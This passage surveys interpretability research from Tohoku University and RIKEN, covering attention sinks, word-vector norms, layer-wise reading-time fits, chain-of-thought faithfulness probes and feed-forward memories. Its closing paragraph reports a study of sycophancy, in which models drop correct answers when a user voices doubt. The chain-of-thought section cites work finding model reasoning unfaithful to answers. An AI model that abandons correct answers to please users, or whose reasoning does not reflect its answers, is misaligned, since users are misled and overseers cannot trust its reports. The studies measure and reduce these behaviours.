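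Members of the Tohoku group have also tested attribution methods. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2025), Mengyu Ye, Kuribayashi, Kobayashi and Suzuki asked whether these methods could identify which example in a prompt shows a model the correct rule. Most of the examples fit more than one rule, and only one example rules out the alternatives. In an invented case, "2, 2 → 4" could mean adding or multiplying, but "3, 5 → 8" can only mean adding. One simple method worked best, and gradient-based methods generally became less useful as models grew. The abstract doesn't mention a norm-based method, so these findings do not show how the lab's own measure would perform.

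### Uptake in other research

By 2026 the norm score had become a standard baseline. The papers on GlobEnc, Value Zeroing and contribution weights all compare their methods with it. *TensorLens* (2026), which describes a method for analysing a whole Transformer at once, cites all three norm papers.

A similar idea appears in methods for saving memory. While a model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in the KV cache. The cache grows with the text, so some methods discard tokens that seem unimportant. A paper on this by Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe has a title that begins "Attention score is not all you need" and ends "Value also matters". *Contribution Weights* groups such methods with the 2020 norms as measures that take value vectors into account. They share that idea, but the grouping doesn't show that the memory-saving methods came from Kobayashi's work.

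### Short value vectors in large models

Models that generate text often give most of their attention to the first token, even when that token means little. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, call this an attention sink and report that engineers already use it to handle long texts and compress models. Like [SEP] in BERT, the first token receives a lot of attention but has a short value vector. In the five Gemma, Llama and Mistral models compared in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the sink's value vector was typically between 0.05 and 0.30 times as long as an ordinary one in the same head.

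Like the 2020 paper, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that attending to a sink token changes almost nothing because the token's value vector is short. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output at many positions.

These papers credit different sources for the observation that sinks have short value vectors. *Contribution Weights* credits Kobayashi and colleagues, from Inui's lab. In the corresponding passages, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* credits three papers from 2023 and 2024, and the paper on hallucination credits Gu and colleagues.

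Newer results also suggest that a sink does more than act as a trash can. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sink's value vector points slightly away from those of other tokens (average cosine about -0.2), while the others point slightly towards one another. When the researchers who proposed contribution weights shortened the sink's vector further, the model's predictions steadily got worse. They conclude that the sink cancels the combined effect of many small attention weights, which would otherwise push the output in a common direction. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that the sink's vectors are short but have a definite structure.

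### The Tohoku papers on sinks

Kobayashi returned to the subject after the doctorate. According to Kobayashi's personal page, Kobayashi began the work on sinks and unusually large values in July 2025 as a visiting researcher at Tohoku, while working as an engineer at the company Preferred Networks. In March 2026 Kobayashi was the last author of two papers on sinks at the annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing.

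大橋 (Ohashi), 木谷 (Kiya) and colleagues (2026), in *注意機構における Attention Sink のバイアス項的解釈* ("Interpreting the attention sink as a bias term"), propose that the attention sink, here the first token, adds nearly the same vector to every token, whatever the text. It would therefore act like a bias term, a fixed vector built into some models. They split attention's output into the part from the first token and the part from all the others, much as the 2020 method does. In most layers of five models, the sink's part was 0.2 to 0.5 times as long as the combined part from the rest of a 512-token text. The sink's part also varied little in direction and length.

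They then replaced the sink's contribution with a fixed average vector calculated in advance. If the sink acts as a constant, this should do little harm. The table shows the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, after this change and after deleting the sink's contribution.

| Model | Built-in bias in attention | Original perplexity | Fixed vector | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
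| Mistral-7B | No | 6.94 | +0.16 | +2.38 |
| Llama-2-7B | No | 7.00 | +0.28 | +1.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 10.44 | +7.31 | +4.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 11.25 | +2.31 | +1.31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Yes | 11.81 | +6.81 | +58.19 |

The prediction held for Mistral and Llama 2. The researchers suggest that in models with a built-in bias, the bias supplies the constant part and the sink is used for something that varies. Qwen3 does not fit this explanation, because it has no such bias, yet the fixed vector did more harm than deletion. Most of that harm came from the early layers, and in the middle layers the replacement did no harm. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, by Gu and colleagues, provides independent evidence for the bias theory. When they gave models an explicit, trainable bias that could absorb attention, the sink moved from the first token to that bias.

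The other March paper, *Attention SinkおよびMassive Activationの発生機序の分解* ("Breaking down how attention sinks and massive activations arise") by 木谷 (Kiya), 大橋 (Ohashi) and colleagues (2026), is about where sinks come from. It also covers massive activations, a few extremely large numbers that often appear in the vector of the sink token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, attribute this overlap largely to the design of modern Transformers.

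The Tohoku researchers separated three features of the first token in Llama-3.2-3B:

- **Its identity.** The first token is normally a special start token. When they moved it to the middle of a text, it still attracted attention from the first layer. Its key vector was only about a quarter as long as an average one, but it pointed much more closely in the direction of the average query (a cosine of 0.521 against 0.010).
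- **Its position number.** Changing the number made little difference to the match between the start token's key and the average query.
- **Its lack of context.** Each token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first can attend only to itself. When the researchers forced another token to do the same, that token became a sink.

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, September 2026), an English paper by the same nine people, extends these experiments to five models. They forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself and measured the share of heads in which it then received more than 30% of the attention on average. That share rose from almost zero to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and 47% in Pythia-1B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Restricting the token's attention in just the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect.

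They suspect the cause is a lack of mixing, since a token that attends only to itself receives a single value vector instead of an average of several. To test this without altering attention, they gave the models texts that repeated one token. All the value vectors are then identical, so averaging them changes nothing. When they inserted a different token near the start, sinks formed at the beginning, where the vectors were still unmixed. The effect was clear in three models, weak in Mistral and barely present in Pythia.

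Neither Japanese paper cites the 2020 norm paper, even though Kobayashi co-wrote all three. The English version does, for its finding about [SEP].

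## Later research by the lab's former students and partners, 2021 to 2026

After the first norm papers, the four students moved on to different questions. Three have stayed in academic research, while Kobayashi now works mainly in industry. Since April 2025 Kobayashi has been an engineer at the Japanese company Preferred Networks, on the team that post-trains its language models. Post-training comes after a model has learned to predict text and teaches it to follow instructions, among other things. Kobayashi had already worked for the company part-time from October 2023 to December 2024, on instruction training for Japanese models, and co-wrote the 2025 technical report on its PLaMo 2 model. Kobayashi continues interpretability research through the visiting post at Tohoku, studying attention sinks.

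### What the length of a word vector measures

Yokoi is an associate professor at the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics (NINJAL) and also holds a post at Tohoku. Word Rotator's Distance had treated a word vector's length as a sign of the word's importance, mainly because this improved similarity scores. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) gave a mathematical reason for doing so.

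They measure how informative a word is by its neighbours. Let p(w′) be the share of the word w′ in a whole collection of texts, and p(w′|w) its share among the words that occur near w. The information that w gives about its neighbours is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(w) = Σ_w′ p(w′|w) log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)].

This is zero if the words around w occur in the same proportions as in the whole collection. Suppose a language had only two possible neighbouring words, both equally common. A word that occurred equally often with each would score 0, and a word that occurred with one of them 90% of the time would score 0.37. In the researchers' data, "the" scored 0.04, while "dasyprocta", a genus of rodents, scored 10.27.

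The result applies to skip-gram with negative sampling, one of the word2vec algorithms. It learns two vectors for each word, u_w for its role as the central word and v_w for its role as a neighbour. If training is perfect, p(w′|w) is proportional to q(w′) exp(u_w · v_w′), where q depends only on word frequency. Probability distributions of this form belong to the exponential family. For two members of the family that are close together, statisticians already knew that twice the KL divergence is approximately a squared distance between the vectors that define them. One member here is the distribution of neighbours around w. The other is the distribution of words in the whole collection, which the researchers represent by the average word vector ū. This gives

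2 KL(w) ≈ ‖G^½ (u_w − ū)‖²,

where the matrix G records how the neighbour vectors vary. In other words, if the vectors are shifted so that the average is at zero and then rescaled, a word's squared length is about twice its information.

To test the formula, Oyama and colleagues trained vectors of 300 numbers on text8, a collection of 17 million words, and separately calculated the KL divergence from word counts. The formula predicts a line with a slope of 1. The measured slope was 1.38, or 0.91 when they replaced the average vector with one based on "the", "of" and "and". Even without shifting or rescaling, a straight line explained 83% of the variation among words that occurred more than 1,000 times.

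Rare words are a problem for both measures. A word that occurs ten times has few neighbours, so their mixture looks unusual by chance. When the researchers shuffled the text at random, which removes any real connection between neighbours, rare words still had high KL divergences. Subtracting an estimate of this bias made squared length better at telling proper nouns from verbs. The probability that a random proper noun scored higher than a random verb rose from 0.66 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance.

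The theory assumes perfect training, and its approximation is weakest for the most informative words, because their neighbours differ most from the average. The theory also applies to the final layer of a language model, which calculates probabilities in the same form. The relationship held approximately in that layer for RoBERTa and Llama 2, though less clearly than for word vectors. The proof does not cover the vectors inside attention that Kobayashi measured. Oyama and colleagues cite the 2020 norm paper only as evidence that less informative tokens tend to have shorter vectors.

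### Inner layers and human reading

Kuribayashi has been an assistant professor at MBZUAI since August 2025 and leads a group there on how machines and people process and acquire language. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) revisits the finding, which Kuribayashi's earlier work helped establish, that larger language models are worse at predicting how people read.

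The comparison depends on surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. According to surprisal theory, people predict upcoming words as they read, so an improbable word takes more effort. Researchers can test how well a model's surprisal predicts how long people spend on each word. Most earlier studies took the probabilities from the model's final layer.

Kuribayashi and colleagues took language models' predictions from every layer with the logit lens, an interpretability technique. Normally only the last layer's vector goes through the final normalization and the matrix that gives each word in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies these two steps to an earlier layer's vector and skips the layers in between, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

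They tested 21 models, with 14 million to 66 billion parameters, on 15 datasets covering four kinds of measurement:

- gaze duration, the time from first looking at a word to moving to another
- self-paced reading, in which people press a button to see the next word
- the Maze task, in which people choose which of two words continues the sentence
- the N400, a brain signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

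For each dataset, they first predicted the measurements from each word's length and frequency and from the properties of the two words before it, including their surprisal. They then added the word's own surprisal and recorded how much the fit improved. The table gives the average improvement in log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000, for layers at different depths.

| Measurement | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
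|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration, Dundee corpus | 16.49 | 17.41 | 10.44 |
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.59 | 21.16 | 7.11 |
| Maze task, Natural Stories | 1.63 | 8.22 | 31.81 |
| N400, Federmeier and others | 0.85 | 9.87 | 27.72 |
| N400, UCL corpus | 57.45 | 14.01 | 32.26 |

The faster responses, gaze duration and self-paced reading, generally matched earlier layers, and the slower Maze and N400 responses matched later ones. The two Natural Stories rows use the same texts, so the texts cannot explain that contrast. The UCL result for the N400 is an exception, but it depends on the technique. With the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, the last fifth of the layers fitted the same data best.

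When the researchers used each model's best layer, larger models did as well as smaller ones or better on average. The exception was the Maze data from Natural Stories, where larger models still did worse. Choosing the best layer could favour large models, because they have more layers to choose from. However, the overall result does not depend on a few layers that happened to do well. In most models with over a billion parameters, about 80% of layers predicted reading times better than any final layer in the same model family did, though the share was much lower in some Pythia models.

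Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers fit fast reading because they use less context, as people with limited working memory do. Early-layer surprisal was most similar to that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous one. In deeper layers, surprisal grew steadily closer to that of the most accurate model in the study.

This work is as much cognitive modelling as interpretability. The logit lens comes from interpretability, but the researchers judge each layer by how well it fits human data, and their conclusions are partly about people. Kuribayashi lists what NLP can tell us about human language as a central research question. A good fit doesn't show that a model and a reader perform the same steps, or that the model uses the predictions read from its inner layers. The pattern was weaker across languages. In tests on 13 languages, an earlier layer fit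 better than the last in 55 of 66 cases, but larger models still did worse in several languages.

### When a model reaches its answer

Kudo is still a doctoral student at Tohoku. Kudo's main interpretability study is about chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The steps look like an explanation, but the model might have reached its answer before writing them. The study first appeared as "Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?" and was published in the Findings of EACL, a European NLP conference, in 2026. The current version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), concludes that the tested models work out the answer while writing the steps.

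The researchers used small arithmetic problems in which each letter stood for a one-digit number. For "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", the models first copied the equations they needed, then wrote "B = 5", "A = 1 + 5" and "A = 6". The prompt included three solved examples in this format, and the models solved nearly all the problems.

To find out when an answer becomes available inside a model, the researchers trained linear probes to read the letters' values from its vectors. They trained a separate probe for each combination of token position, layer and letter, using 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000 others. No equation appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing sums. The table shows the best accuracy for the final answer in Qwen2.5-7B, before and after the model began to write its reasoning.

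| Example problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | 17.2% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | 18.1% | 100% |

C is irrelevant in the fourth problem. Probes for its value never exceeded 44%, which suggests that the model does not fully work out numbers that don't affect the answer. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, gave similar results on the third problem type.

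However, the models did some of the computation earlier. In the third problem type, probes could read the intermediate value B with 50.5% accuracy before Qwen2.5-7B began writing, and with 67.4% accuracy before the 32-billion-parameter version did. Kudo and colleagues count a value as computed only when a probe reaches 90% accuracy, so their main measure leaves out this partial progress.

A probe can also detect information that the model never uses, so the researchers used activation patching to test whether the vectors affected the output. They ran the model on one problem and saved its vectors, then ran it on a second problem and replaced some of its vectors with the saved ones. Each replacement covered one equation and four layers. If the model then gave the first problem's answer, the saved vectors must have influenced the output.

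Replacing vectors in the written reasoning often changed the final answer, while replacing vectors in the original problem had little effect. The same was true of intermediate steps. Changing the copy of "B = 2 + 3" in the reasoning affected whether Qwen2.5-7B later wrote "B = 5", but changing the equation in the problem had almost no effect. Any partial result from the model's first reading of the problem therefore seems to matter little in Qwen2.5-7B, though some other model families showed a weak effect.

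These tests support a narrow kind of faithfulness, in which the final answer depends on the written steps. During patching, the researchers fixed the text of the reasoning and let the model generate only the token they were testing. They did not test whether a model sometimes generates steps to fit an answer it has already computed. The problems also require several steps, and models may handle easier questions differently. Kudo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cox in which probes could predict a model's answers to some questions, such as ones about sports, before the reasoning began. They also cite two groups who altered the text of a model's reasoning and concluded that the reasoning was not faithful enough to the answer.

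### Feed-forward memories and sparse autoencoders

Suzuki's group at Tohoku has studied what information the feed-forward network adds, which Kobayashi's 2023 paper did not measure. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of finding that information. Kuribayashi proposed the comparison, and Mengyu Ye, a doctoral student in Suzuki's lab, led the work.

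The first way is to read the network directly. Its output is a sum,

output = Σ_i a_i v_i + b,

where each v_i is a vector fixed after training and a_i is a number that depends on the input. Geva and others pointed out in 2021 that this works like a memory. The input is compared with a stored key for each unit i, and a match brings up the value v_i. A researcher can collect the texts that give a unit its highest a_i and look for what they have in common.

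A single unit in a model often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder instead. This separate network learns a large set of feature vectors and uses them to rebuild the model's vectors. Its training penalizes using many features at once, which should make each feature correspond to a single idea. The disadvantages are that it requires extra training, rebuilds the vectors imperfectly, and may learn some features that reflect the autoencoder rather than the model.

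Ye and colleagues tested both on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders, using five language models. They also tested a version of the feed-forward network that kept only its ten largest a_i, and a network with random, untrained parameters. The table shows some scores for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Test | Sparse autoencoder | Feed-forward network | Ten largest only | Random network |
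|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Splitting one concept among features (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Removing a misleading association | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Share of the output's variation reproduced | 0.699 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |

In the first test, a language model describes what a feature responds to and uses the description to predict the feature's response to new text. The autoencoder did slightly better on this test and on a second test, which involved removing misleading associations such as those between gender and profession, although the researchers found the second test highly unstable. The feed-forward network was less likely to split one concept among several features, and it reproduces its own output perfectly by definition.

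Ye and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders offer only a limited advantage, and that researchers should compare new methods with the original network. The scores support using that baseline but are weaker evidence that either method explains the model well. The random network came close to the trained one on the first two tests, so these tests hardly distinguish between them. The version with the ten largest values nearly matched the autoencoder's descriptions, but it reproduced only 16% of the output's variation.

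A human check gave a similar result. One of the researchers examined 50 features from each method without knowing which method they came from, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the feed-forward features and 35 of the autoencoder features. Transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the feed-forward network's output from its input, had only 23 unclear features. But most of the clear transcoder features responded to surface patterns such as a particular word.

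The methods also found different things. Only 527 of the network's 9,216 value vectors closely matched a transcoder feature, and 66% of the transcoder's 16,384 features had no similar vector in the network. The transcoder may have broken the network's vectors into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the model does not use. Ye and colleagues could not tell which. They made this comparison in only one layer of one model.

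### The RIKEN team's aims

Benjamin Heinzerling is deputy director of Inui's Natural Language Understanding Team at RIKEN AIP. Tohoku NLP Group also lists him as a specially appointed associate professor at Tohoku University's Center for Language AI Research. In a 2024 paper, Heinzerling and Inui found that language models represent quantities such as birth years along directions in their vectors, and that moving a vector along one of these directions changes the model's output.

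Heinzerling, Yokoi and Kobayashi taught a 90-minute tutorial, "Internal Mechanisms of Language Models: Analysis and Interpretation" (RIKEN AIP, 2025), on 10 March 2025 at the annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing in Nagasaki. It presented the RIKEN team's work and the former students' work to the Japanese NLP community as a single subject.

The team set out its aims in a March 2026 poster, RIKEN AIP's *Natural Language Understanding Team*. It states that a mechanistic understanding of generative AI is necessary for safety, fairness and trustworthiness, and it divides the work into three levels:

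- **Neurons:** what individual neurons do.
- **Representations:** what information a model's vectors contain and how the model uses it.
- **Algorithms:** how a model reasons its way to an answer, and which components carry out the steps.

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, including Yokoi and Inui, examined whether a model's vector representations distinguish different people, places and organizations. Telling these apart is difficult because one name can refer to several things, as "Washington" can mean a president or a state, and one thing can have several names. The researchers grouped the vectors for different mentions by similarity and checked whether each group corresponded to one entity.

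According to RIKEN AIP, each group contained few mentions of other entities (high precision), and few mentions of the same entity ended up elsewhere (high recall). The information that identifies an entity occupied a small number of dimensions in the early layers, and models with better representations made more consistent predictions. The findings show what the vectors contain, but they establish only a correlation between better representations and consistent predictions.

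Another study on the poster, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, relates more directly to safety. It examines models' tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user expresses mild doubt. The researchers used linear probes to trace this behaviour to a few attention heads in the middle layers. Adjusting the output of those heads made the model abandon correct answers less often, including on other question-answering tests.
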